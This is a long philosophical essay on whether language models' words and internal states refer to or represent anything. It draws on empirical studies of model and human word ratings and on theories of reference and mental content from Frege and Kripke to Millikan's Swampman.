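
*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) examined whether models use what they have learned about experience the way people do. It asked 21 models for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe. Another model sorted the responses into four categories: senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social life, and purely verbal association.

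The models gave many more verbal associations than people did, and far fewer emotions and inner states. For each category, the team checked whether the words that drew many such responses from people also drew many from the model. The best model's correlation with people averaged about 0.37, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97. Larger models didn't do reliably better. People were given the words in German and the models in English, which may have widened the gap. But a second experiment with different words and categories gave a similar result (0.33 against 0.91).

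The models did much better when the question named the category. When they rated how strongly they related 751 nouns to categories such as colour, emotion or morality, the best model's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's, against a human ceiling of 0.89. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Chlapanis and colleagues also found internal features in Google's Gemma models that corresponded to some of these categories, and strengthening one made the model produce more properties of that kind. So the models seem to have learned a good deal about which words people connect with sensation and emotion, but they don't use much of it unless prompted.

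### Where models and people rate words differently

The most detailed comparison of human and model ratings is by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used existing ratings of about 4,400 English words by thousands of people, and gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. Seven of the rated features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, were not directly sensory. Six were sensory, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concerned movements of body parts, such as the hands or torso.

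They then asked whether a model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. The table shows for how many features the team found no credible evidence that the model did worse:

| Model | Images in training | Non-sensory (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

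Agreement was therefore weakest on the features that depend most on the body. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because people seldom describe movements in writing, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. A second analysis compared the overall pattern of similarities among words and showed a less regular decline. For the OpenAI models, agreement was only slightly lower on sensory features than on non-sensory ones, but fell sharply on movement. For the Google models, it fell sharply on both.

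GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text. To see whether this had helped, the team checked whether these models improved most on features that are closely related to vision in people's ratings. They did. An earlier version of the study, Xu, Peng and colleagues' *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), gives some of the correlations with average human ratings:

| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
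|---|---|---|
| How easy the thing is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| How much people experience it by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How much people experience it with the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The strength of a feature's link to vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, but only 26 per cent for Gemini's improvement over PaLM. GPT-4 also improved on touch, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that knowledge gained through images can spread to related senses.

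The images probably do not explain most of the improvement. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, which OpenAI has not fully disclosed, and Gemini matched people on none of the sensory features despite its training on images. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, which was trained only on text, performed about as well as GPT-4. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes another study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's ratings. That training added no sensory input, although the ratings came from people with sensory experience.

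The task also measures only how well a model can estimate human sensory experience. When the team asked the models how much they themselves experienced things through the senses, the models answered that they had no body, so the team asked how much human beings experience those things instead. A model can answer that question well from what people report, just as someone with no sense of smell can know that other people find roses fragrant.

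### Colour without sight

People born blind provide a better test of whether someone can understand colour without seeing it. According to Xu and colleagues, earlier research shows that they can represent colour concepts much as sighted people do. John Locke, by contrast, thought that they might learn isolated facts about colours but would not really understand them.

Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found nearly the opposite in "Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults" (2021). Blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say bananas are yellow or stop signs are red, but they reasoned about colour in the same way. Both groups thought two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to be the same colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. They also made similar judgments about objects the researchers had made up.

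Kim and her colleagues concluded that conversation is better at conveying how colour works than at conveying arbitrary facts about which things are which colour. Similarly, language models learn what a birthday is more easily than they learn any particular person's birthday.

However, blind people learn from more than text. They touch bananas, feel the warmth of the sun and can ask the people around them questions. They also learn from far less language than language models do. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate* (King, 2024) cites estimates that a child encounters about 10 million words or word pieces a year, while a language model learns from around 300 billion, which would take the child 30,000 years. So the studies show that we can understand colour without seeing it, but not that we could understand it without any senses.

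### The same structure, different things

Even if text can teach a model every relation between its concepts, that might not settle which things the concepts are about. The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem in 1928 in reply to Russell, who had argued the year before that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things.

Newman pointed out that structure alone tells us almost nothing. Suppose we know that Oslo is north of Berlin and Berlin is north of Rome, but we forget what the names and "north of" mean. All we have left is that three things stand in a certain order. Any three things will do, such as a spoon, a shoe and the Moon, because we can always define a relation that puts them in that order. More generally, take a set S with a relation R and any other set T with the same number of members. Pair each member x of S with a member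 f(x) of T, then define a new relation R′:

R′ holds between f(x) and f(y) exactly when R holds between x and y.

T now has the same structure as S. So if we know only that the world has a certain structure, we know only how many things it contains.

The obvious answer is that R′ has to be a real relation, such as causation, not one we invented for the purpose. A large and detailed structure might then fit only one part of the world. Chalmers thinks a pure thinker could have the concept of a cause, which would let it limit the relations in this way. But we would still need to explain why that concept is about causes.

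Hilary Putnam made a related argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Imagine that someone swaps the referents of "Kalai" and "Einstein", so that each name stands for the other man. To compensate, she also changes what every description applies to. "Was born in autumn" used to apply to Kalai, so it now applies to Einstein. Since "Kalai" now stands for Einstein, the sentence "Kalai was born in autumn" is still true. If we write π(x) for the thing that replaces x, the rule is:

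- a name that stood for x now stands for π(x);
- a description that applied to x now applies to π(x).

If we shuffle which things the names in a language stand for in any way, and adjust what its relation words stand for to match, every sentence stays true or false as before. So even the complete list of true sentences would not determine what the names stand for.

Putnam's argument applies to people as well as to models. He attacked the idea that our words refer to whatever would make our theories true. Most philosophers conclude that something else must help fix reference, such as a causal link between a name and its bearer. Experience may supply that link, but only if it does more than add sentences to our theories.

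Putnam's argument also implies that uncertainty about reference can't explain a wrong birthday, because "Kalai was born on 3 July" is false both before and after the referents are swapped.

### A disease that existed only on paper

Another limit is that text can describe in detail something that doesn't exist. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that the researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her collaborators invented a disease called bixonimania. They put two reports about it, since removed, on a preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review. Chatbots, including Microsoft's Copilot in April 2024, then began to treat the disease as real.

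This failure differed from the one in the medical test by Omar and colleagues, where models explained "Helkand Disease" although nobody had written about it. With bixonimania, the chatbots were repeating someone else's invention, which may have reached them through their training or a web search. Their statements were false, so they still count as hallucinations, but checking them against the reports might have found nothing wrong.

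More experience of the world would not have prevented this. A doctor who has treated thousands of patients knows from experience what the ordinary medical words in such a report stand for, but she could still believe the report. To find out whether the disease exists, she would need other evidence, such as patients who have it or independent studies. Ten websites repeating the same two preprints would add almost no evidence.

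Some of that evidence can come from text. Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page, and if the page explains that researchers made the disease up, a later model could learn, without ever seeing a patient, that it doesn't exist.

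## When does a name refer to anything?

Putnam's argument about swapped referents doesn't establish what connects the name "Kalai" with one particular man. Philosophers have given two main answers. According to the description theory, a name refers to whoever fits what its users believe about its bearer. According to the causal theory, it refers to the person its use traces back to. The theories differ most for speakers who have their facts wrong, as language models often do.

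### Names as short descriptions

People once had to discover that the morning star is the evening star, although both names refer to Venus. Gottlob Frege explained this in 1892 by giving names two kinds of meaning. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes these as a name's reference, which is the object itself, and its sense, which is the way the name presents that object. Russell went further and treated an ordinary name as an abbreviated description, so "Aristotle" might be short for "the teacher of Alexander the Great".

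The theory, as the philosopher Koch sets it out in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, is roughly that a name refers to an object if competent users associate the name with a description that fits only that object, or fits it best.

This theory explains how we can talk about people who died long before we were born. It might also let a model refer to Einstein, since the model's training text contains many descriptions that fit only him. But Koch doubts that a model could meet the theory's conditions, because it would need to know things and to separate the facts that belong to the meaning of "Barack Obama" from those that merely happen to be true of him.

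### A chain back to the first naming

Saul Kripke attacked the description theory in 1970 lectures later published as *Naming and Necessity*. One of his arguments is that people can use a name to refer to someone even if they don't know enough to distinguish that person from others. Someone may know only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist, which is true of many other people, but if she asks whether Feynman is alive, her question is still about him.

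Another argument against the description theory is that people can be wrong about the person they name. Richard Dedekind was the first to discover the axioms of arithmetic named after the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, but many people know of Peano only as their discoverer. If the theory were right, those people would be talking about Dedekind whenever they said "Peano".

Kripke also imagined a case about Kurt Gödel, whom most people know only as the man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. In this case, an unknown man called Schmidt did the work and Gödel stole the manuscript. The description then fits Schmidt, yet someone who says "Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete" seems to have said something false about Gödel rather than something true about Schmidt.

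In Kripke's alternative, parents name a baby and mention him to their friends, who mention him to others. A speaker far along this chain can refer to him even if she has forgotten where she heard the name and everything she believes about him is wrong. The first naming may involve pointing at the thing or describing it. Each person who picks up the name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark starts a new chain.

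Defenders of the description theory can reply that people associate "Gödel" with a more careful description, such as "the man from whom this use of the name descends". This description picks out the right man, but only because it includes Kripke's chain. Other critics question the intuition that the speaker is talking about Gödel. In "Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style" (2004), Edouard Machery and colleagues reported that students in Hong Kong were more likely than American students to say that the speaker was talking about Schmidt. Kripke's cases are strong evidence against the simple description theory, but they don't settle how every name works.

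### When the chain leads to the wrong place

In "The Causal Theory of Names" (1973), Gareth Evans pointed out that an unbroken chain of speakers can lead back to something the name no longer refers to. "Madagascar" apparently began as a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report and applied the name to the island. He presumably meant to use it as his informants did, so by Kripke's rule it should still refer to the mainland, but it refers to the island.

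Evans's solution was that a name refers to the main source of the information speakers associate with it, which he called the dominant source. The information doesn't have to be accurate, but it has to come from the thing named. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) retells another of his examples, in which a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Years later a stranger settles there, and the old villagers take him for Turnip. At first the name still refers to the man who left. As the villagers get to know the newcomer, more and more of what they believe about "Turnip" comes from him, and eventually the name refers to him.

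### Names with nothing at the other end

In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier predicted the position of an unseen planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position. In 1859 he used similar reasoning about Mercury and concluded that something was orbiting even closer to the Sun. Astronomers called it Vulcan, and some reported seeing it. Vulcan doesn't exist, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's orbit without it.

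Le Verrier was as sincere about Vulcan as he had been about Neptune, and he used much the same methods for both. No one could have learned from his writings alone that only one of the two planets was real.

Philosophers disagree about a sentence such as "Vulcan has two moons". On Russell's theory, "Vulcan" stands for a description such as "the planet that orbits between Mercury and the Sun". If V(x) means that x fits this description and M(x) means that x has two moons, the sentence says:

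∃x (V(x) ∧ ∀y (V(y) → y = x) ∧ M(x))

"Vulcan has two moons" means that exactly one thing fits the description of Vulcan and that it has two moons. Nothing fits the description, so the sentence is false. "Vulcan does not have two moons" is true if it means that no such planet with two moons exists, but false if it means that there is such a planet and it has some other number of moons.

According to Strawson, the sentence presupposes that Vulcan exists. Vulcan does not exist, so the sentence is neither true nor false, although it still has meaning.

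Keith Donnellan gave a causal account in "Speaking of Nothing" (1974). If tracing a name's uses back leads to a point where no referent could have entered, such as a mistake or an invention, the name's history ends in what he called a block. "Vulcan does not exist" is true if and only if the history of "Vulcan" ends in a block. This rule states when the sentence is true, not what it means, so astronomers could find out that there was no such planet without studying the history of the word. Donnellan thought it best to say that a child who says that Santa Claus will come tonight has not expressed a proposition, meaning a claim that could be true or false.

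| | "Vulcan has two moons" | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | False | It says that there is such a planet |
| Strawson | Neither true nor false | It presupposes that there is such a planet |
| Donnellan | Not true, and probably no claim at all | The name's history ends in a block |

Strawson's verdict is convincing for only some sentences, as he came to accept. In 1964 he discussed the claim that the king of France visited an exhibition yesterday, which seems false if we are discussing who went to the exhibition. The same contrast appears with invented entities. "Methods in Intelligent Human took place in Kyoto" sounds as though it doesn't refer to anything. But if someone includes Methods in Intelligent Human in a list of conferences that Kyoto has hosted, most of us would call that entry false. So Strawson seems to have identified a real difference in how we react, which depends partly on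 the topic of conversation. It is less clear that the sentences differ in truth value.

Sherlock Holmes is a different kind of case, because Arthur Conan Doyle never thought he was describing a real detective. Frege thought that a name in fiction, such as "Odysseus", could have a sense without a reference. On that view, "Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" is neither true nor false as a claim about London, but we can still count it as true if it is short for "In the stories, Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street". Some philosophers, including Kripke, have held that Conan Doyle created a fictional character, an abstract thing rather like a plot, which has never lived anywhere. If so, "Holmes is one of the most popular characters in fiction" is about that character.

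### Can a model join the chain?

Putnam imagined an ant that crawls across the sand and happens to trace a recognisable caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and does not intend to depict him. Putnam thought the line was therefore not a picture of Churchill, however good the likeness, although we could use it as one.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt the example to words. A trail of ants in the sand happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Your friend Luke, who knows of Peano only from one short, mistaken article, texts you the same sentence. Luke has said something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel, while the ants have said nothing. They argue that this is because Luke got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

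Now suppose a model learns from the same article and produces the same sentence. Critics of language models, including those who use the octopus argument, point out that the model has only the forms of words to learn from. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these forms come with histories. The people who wrote the training text were already using "Peano" to refer to Peano, and a word's history can determine what it refers to even when the speaker doesn't know that history. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, for example, but "beech" still refers to beeches when they say it.

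On this view, the important question is whether a model belongs to our linguistic community. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that the usual reasons for excluding it (no senses, no experience, few true beliefs) would also exclude people who plainly do refer, but they do not claim to have proved that it belongs.

The last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with anyone is through a screen that responds to his brainwaves, on which he learns to write messages. If he writes about Peano, most of us would probably accept that he means Peano. This shows that a speaker doesn't need ordinary experience of the world to refer to something. The example is less helpful for deciding whether models refer, because Izzy is a human being who can want things and presumably means it when he writes "Get me out of here!"

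### Does a speaker have to intend to refer?

Kripke's condition that a speaker must intend to keep the name's reference is the main obstacle for models. Mandelkern and Linzen reject a demanding version, which requires the speaker to intend to refer to whoever fits her beliefs, because Luke would then be referring to Gödel. They accept that something weaker may be necessary, such as an unspoken intention to use words as one's community does. Young children seem to have this intention, but ants do not. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have it.

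Koch assumes that models have no intentions and argues that they can refer anyway. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, a later reply to critics, Koch explains that Kripke required speakers to intend to keep a name's reference because people are free to give a name a new use, as when someone names a pet aardvark "Napoleon". Koch argues that a model doesn't need this intention because developers design it to continue the uses in its training text, which keeps the reference constant.

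That seems too quick, because a model can use a name in a new way. If a user writes that her aardvark is called Napoleon and asks for a feeding schedule, a chatbot will use "Napoleon" for the aardvark. The name then has one history in the training text and another in the conversation, and the model's design alone doesn't determine which one fixes what the name refers to. A natural answer is that it refers to whatever the user meant by it, since the model got it from her. Koch allows for this kind of borrowing within a chat.

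*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training does not connect a model to the chain at all. It compares the training text to a shelf of philosophy books that someone uses only to count how often "and" occurs, a task for which the meanings of the sentences are irrelevant. The essay still concludes that a chatbot's names can refer, because its designers intended it to produce true answers. A thermostat's display is about the temperature for a similar reason. (Part of the essay's evidence is ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which carries little weight.)

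Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) give the strongest version of the demand for an intention in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. In one of their examples, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window", though everyone else can see what it is. Most people would say that her statement is false, so the meaning of "bat" must have depended on what she had in mind. They argue that something similar holds for every word, because any string of sounds or letters could have meant something else. They conclude that a model's output means nothing, because the model has no suitable intentions or beliefs. In their view, we treat the output as meaningful by pretending that a competent speaker produced it, which gives it only what they call "ersatz" meaning.

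Part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case rests on the doubtful claim that a model represents "bat" with the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant, and "Muhammad" with one vector for millions of people. That is true of the vector at the model's input. But as the model processes a passage, each layer adds information from the surrounding words, which is how Gemma 2 can associate "Jordan" with basketball when "Michael" comes before it. So a model can have different internal states for the two kinds of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that neither state is about bats, but they would then need a general theory of what makes an internal state about something, which the next section discusses.

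Their example also shows too little. Sita's intention settles which of two established meanings her word has, but it doesn't follow that a word loses its established meaning when nobody intends anything. In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes two sources of meaning in human speech, what speakers intend and the language they use. On this view, a model's output has only the second source, so it differs from human speech but still has meaning. This seems the more plausible view for names already in circulation.

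### Models as libraries

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explore how far we can explain a model's words without attributing mental states to it. Suppose a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because it descends from a word that the biographer wrote. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative reference. If a model is like a library or a photocopier, all its reference must be derivative.

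Language models write sentences that aren't in their training text, which makes it harder to explain how the names in them refer. Lederman and Mahowald first consider a program that picks single words at random from its training text. Each word may inherit a referent, but a string such as "Shakespeare was born in 1564" would appear only by chance, and they judge that it would not be a meaningful sentence. They then consider a program that takes a real sentence and replaces the name with another. If it produces "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful, because the name comes from one source and the structure from another.

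Some argue that language models inherit the referents of their words, and the structure that holds those words together, from their training text as a whole. Models produce intelligible text because they learned from intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. Since intelligible sentences can be false, invented details about real people count as meaningful falsehoods.

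Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that if English words had quite different meanings but occurred in the same patterns, the model would learn the same weights, so it is sensitive to patterns and not to meaning. But a photocopier would also make the same copy of a page whatever the words meant, and they agree that photocopies have meaning. They can still respond that a photocopier reproduces its source faithfully, whereas a model takes text apart and recombines it. The more a sentence departs from anything a person wrote, the less the comparison with copying supports the claim that it has meaning.

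Names that a model invents are the hardest case for the library view. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name and state true facts about the person without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet on behalf of the third estate, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take Starlight to be Robespierre. Presumably nobody had called him that before, so the name could not have inherited its reference to him from the training text.

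They consider whether the name might get its reference from the intentions of the people who rated the model's answers in training, its designers, the user or the reader, and they doubt all four. If a random process had produced the same prompt, for example, no user would have intended anything, but the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre. A simpler explanation is that the model itself intends the name to stand for him. On a theory called interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Anyone who thinks this theory might be true should therefore count the example as some evidence that models have intentions.

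The description does not clearly single out Robespierre, which weakens the example. Saint-Just also sat on the Committee and died in the same reaction, while Sieyès, who survived the Revolution, wrote the best-known pamphlet for the third estate. "Marion Starlight" may refer to Robespierre only because we settled on him as the best fit. To test this, we could stop the model after its description and ask it many times from that same point who the person is. If it always answered "Robespierre", that would support the idea that the name already stood for him. If the answers varied, there may have been no fact about whom the model meant.

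### Letting the interpreter's interests decide

Cappelen and Dever agree that reference depends on history and surroundings, but think philosophers have built too many human peculiarities into the theory. Their imaginary program, SmartCredit, gives a woman named Lucie a poor credit score. No one ever pointed Lucie out to the program, and it has no intention to refer to her. They therefore adapt Evans's idea that a system can refer to whatever is the dominant source of a body of information it received. If most of the information in the file comes from Lucie, the score is about her, even if some of the entries are wrong.

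It is not always obvious which source is dominant. Cappelen and Dever propose choosing the interpretation that gives us, the interpreters, the most knowledge. They adapt this from Timothy Williamson, whose version maximizes the speaker's knowledge. In his example, a man who believes he can read character from faces looks at a woman and says that she has three qualities, all of which she lacks. A woman in New Zealand has all three. The man is talking about the woman he can see, because he knows that she is in front of him and could know nothing about the woman in New Zealand. If we instead wanted to make as many of his beliefs true as possible, we would say that he was talking about the woman in New Zealand.

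This avoids the question of what a model intends, but it faces two objections. Lederman and Mahowald object that a reader can learn as much from words the wind carved in sand as from the same words on a page, so a theory based on the reader needs some other way to tell them apart. The dominant-source rule may provide one, since no source supplied information to the wind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise the problem of shared names. If most of the training text about "Muhammad" concerns a famous boxer, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score might be referring to the boxer. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the relevant source is the customer's file, but they would then need a way to decide which information belongs to which use of a name.

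### Four outputs compared

The table shows whether a name in a model's output would refer to a real person under each theory. If reference requires an intention and models have none, none of the four names refers to anyone. The other theories agree about the famous name and the fictional one but differ about the other two.

| Theory | Famous name (Albert Einstein) | Obscure name (Leo Barnhorst) | Fictional name (Sherlock Holmes) | Newly assembled name that matches a real person |
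|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Yes | Only if the model's description fits him | No | Only if she fits the description |
| Causal chain, if models can join it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Library | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Intention required | No | No | No | No |
| Dominant source | Yes | Probably | No | Probably not |

Gemma 2 2B had no correct facts about the basketball player Barnhorst and gave his birthplace as Berlin. On the description theory, the name might therefore refer to nobody, or to some athlete who was born in Berlin. On the causal theory, the model made a false statement about Barnhorst, because the user had already used the name for him in the question. The dominant-source rule gives a less certain result. If the model's associations with "Barnhorst" come mostly from text about German footballers, very little of the information has Barnhorst as its source.

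The chain of uses of the name "Holmes" leads back to Conan Doyle's writing, so the name doesn't refer to a real detective. If fictional characters exist, it may refer to one of them. Either way, a model's statement that Holmes lived on Baker Street correctly reports the stories, which is why fictional names cause less trouble than names the model makes up.

The most revealing case is a name the model has newly assembled. Suppose a user asks for papers on beekeeping and the model credits one to "Orla Benfield", a name it put together from familiar parts. A dentist in Leeds happens to have that name. The model would have written the same thing if she had never been born, so the match is as accidental as the ant's likeness of Churchill. The causal and library views imply that the sentence is not about her. The description theory implies the same unless she happens to have written such a paper.

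In practice it may be impossible to tell whether a match is accidental. If the dentist's website was in the training text, it may have made "Benfield" slightly more likely to follow "Orla", but none of these theories has a threshold for how much influence is enough for the name to refer to the dentist. Even names used in tests can match real people by accident. Ferrando and colleagues used "Wilson Brown" for a nonexistent basketball player, but many real people must have that name.

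Software package names work differently because the registry assigns each name to at most one package, regardless of the name's history. If an attacker registers a name that a model invented, the name then refers to the attacker's package, which makes slopsquatting possible.

### False statements and statements about nothing

Even if models inherit reference from the people who wrote their training text, what they write can still be false. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano, but his message is wrong. The causal theory makes it easy to be wrong about someone because it requires so little knowledge to refer to him. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays for Kalai were false statements about Kalai because the name referred to him.

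By contrast, if a model writes that the invented conference Methods in Intelligent Human first met in Kyoto in 1998, the name's history ends in the program that Jung and Gonen used to make up names. Donnellan calls this a block, so on his theory the sentence probably makes no claim. For Strawson it is neither true nor false, and only Russell's theory makes it false. Some hallucinations may therefore not be about anything. This is a good reason to define hallucination as a statement that is false or unsupported, because the sentence about Kyoto is unsupported on all three theories.

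Whichever theory is right, a correction to the sentence about Kyoto has to say that the conference does not exist. Changing the date to 1999, or marking it as unknown, would imply that the conference had a real date.

A sentence can also harm someone it does not refer to. If a chatbot invents a fraud case and names the culprit as Orla Benfield, the causal theory may imply that the claim is not about a real dentist in Leeds who has that name. Her patients could still connect the accusation to her when they search for the name.

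## Must an internal state have a causal history to represent something?

A name in a model's output may inherit its referent from the people who used the name before. The model's internal states can't inherit a referent this way, because nobody uses them to communicate. When the feature for familiar names becomes active inside Gemma 2, no convention determines what that activity represents, so if it represents anything, something else must determine what.

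Philosophers asked the same question about brains long before language models existed. A pattern of firing neurons can apparently be about dogs, although nobody decided that it should be. A state's content is what it represents. A theory of content has to explain how a state can be about a thing and still be wrong about it, and the error is usually the hardest part to explain.

### Why mistakes are hard to explain

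According to causal theories of mental content, an internal state represents what causes it rather than whatever it resembles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this with a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin called Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both twins, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera. On these theories, a thought is likewise about dogs because dogs cause it.

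But a causal link alone doesn't explain how a thought can be false. Colleen's spots mean measles only if she has measles. If strawberries gave her the rash, the spots never meant measles, however much they looked like it. The sentence "Colleen has measles" means the same thing whether or not she has measles, so it can be false, and so can a thought.

Suppose dogs usually cause a certain state in someone, but one evening a fox causes it. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about anything that is a dog or a fox, and she was right, even though we would like to say that she mistook a fox for a dog. This is the disjunction problem, which Jerry Fodor made famous in 1984. A causal theory must explain why the state is about dogs but not about foxes, drugs or even the image of a dog on the retina, without assuming that the state already means "dog".

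### Dretske's learning period

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske proposed that a signal r carries the information that s is F if

P(s is F | r) = 1,

given what the receiver already knows, as long as that knowledge doesn't make it certain without the signal. This is a strict condition. A doorbell carries the information that someone is at the door only if nothing else ever makes it ring.

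No signal can carry false information on this definition, so Dretske added a learning period to explain error. A teacher shows a child dogs in good light until one of the child's internal states responds to dogs and not to foxes or stuffed toys. That state then has the function of indicating dogs, and if a fox later triggers it, the child has made a mistake.

Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. He also pointed out that a fox seen just before the end would have set off the state too, so the training fits "dog or fox" as well as "dog". The teacher may have intended "dog", but intentions are themselves about things, which is what the theory is meant to explain. It is easier to say when a language model's learning ended, because its training stops at a definite point. Fodor's second objection still applies, because nobody can show a model every misleading name in advance.

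### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution was that mistakes depend on correct uses, but not the reverse. In simplified form, a state means "dog" if:

1. it is a law that dogs cause the state;
2. anything else that causes it does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round;
3. this dependence holds now, and not only as a fact about how the creature learned.

Foxes cause the state only when someone mistakes them for dogs, so if dogs stopped causing it, foxes would too. Dogs would still cause it even if foxes stopped. The third condition excludes cases like that of Pavlov's dogs. They salivated at a bell only because food had already made them salivate, but their salivation was not a thought about food.

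The hardest case comes from Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, who argued in 1994 that a well-placed electrode could activate the state directly, whether or not dogs ever did. If so, the second condition fails for almost any brain state. It is also unclear why foxes' ability to activate the state should depend on dogs' ability to do so. The natural explanation is that the state means "dog" and foxes look like dogs, but that assumes the meaning Fodor set out to explain.

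### Functions that come from selection

Ruth Millikan bases her answer on biological function. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. They exist today because past hearts pumped blood, so their function is to pump, and the noise is a side effect. A heart that stops pumping still has this function but fails to perform it. Theories that explain content through such functions are called teleosemantic.

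The encyclopedia's example is a population of rabbits in which some have neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. These rabbits survive more often and pass the neurons on. The neurons then have the function of registering dogs, so firing at a fox-shaped bush is an error. The neurons can have this function without being right very often. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that prey animals can tolerate many false alarms, because missing one predator may be fatal.

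Fodor replied that selection doesn't settle whether the neurons represent dogs or things that look like dogs, because freezing at every dog-like shape would have saved the same rabbits. Millikan and Karen Neander answered that dogs eat rabbits and lookalikes don't, so only dogs explain why the neurons survived. But by that reasoning the neurons may mean "predator" rather than "dog", since they would have helped the rabbits in the same way if the dogs had been wolves. Selection explains how a state can be wrong better than it explains exactly what the state means.

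Natural selection also can't have produced a neuron for film stars. Many philosophers therefore count learning as a form of selection, which makes the theory easier to apply to language models.

### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp where he is standing. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into a molecular duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy articles. Davidson thought Swampman could not recognise the friends, because he had never met them, and could not mean what Davidson meant by "house", because he had never learned the word.

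Millikan had already accepted this sort of consequence in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), where she concluded that an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs, intentions or hopes. No process of selection produced the double's states, so they have no functions and can't malfunction. By the same reasoning, the organ in Swampman's chest pumps blood but doesn't have the function of pumping it.

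Defenders of her view compare it to the discovery that water is H₂O. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemistry would not be water, even if most people called it that. Similarly, they argue, a theory of representation describes the creatures that actually exist, all of which have histories, so our intuitions about a freak accident should carry little weight against it.

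Critics reply that the false water differs from real water in its structure, whereas Swampman differs from Davidson only in his past. If a dog growls and Swampman backs away, we would explain this as we would for Davidson, by saying that he thinks the dog may bite. It seems odd to deny that Swampman thinks this if the explanation works equally well for both.

The critics seem right that a state can have some content without a causal history. But a history may be necessary for thoughts about particular things. When Swampman greets one of Davidson's friends by name, nothing about him connects the name to that friend rather than to an identical twin, since he has met neither. His thought that two and two make four doesn't seem to need any such connection.

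A language model could have a swamp twin too. Suppose a faulty program filled a disk with random numbers that happened to match the weights of a trained model. The chance is effectively zero, but the resulting model would answer every question as the original does. On Millikan's theory, its states would represent nothing. By contrast, ordinary copies of a trained model descend from the original and can inherit its functions, much as offspring do.

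### Theories that do not need a past

On the conceptual role theory, Swampman has thoughts from the start, because his states already have the right connections with one another and with his behaviour. The difficulty is to separate errors from differences in meaning. If someone believes that whales are fish, her "whale" state leads to unusual conclusions. Either she is wrong about whales or she has a slightly different concept, and the role alone doesn't settle which. (Putnam's shuffled referents raise a further problem, since the same roles can fit different things.)

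Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett attribute beliefs wherever doing so explains behaviour well. The hardest case for them is Ned Block's "Blockhead" (1981), a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Attributing beliefs to it would explain its behaviour perfectly, but most people doubt that it would think. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, mentions Drew McDermott's reply that nobody could build such a table. Even with only ten sensible options at each of a hundred steps, it would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. This removes the practical worry, but Block's argument requires only that such a machine be possible in principle.

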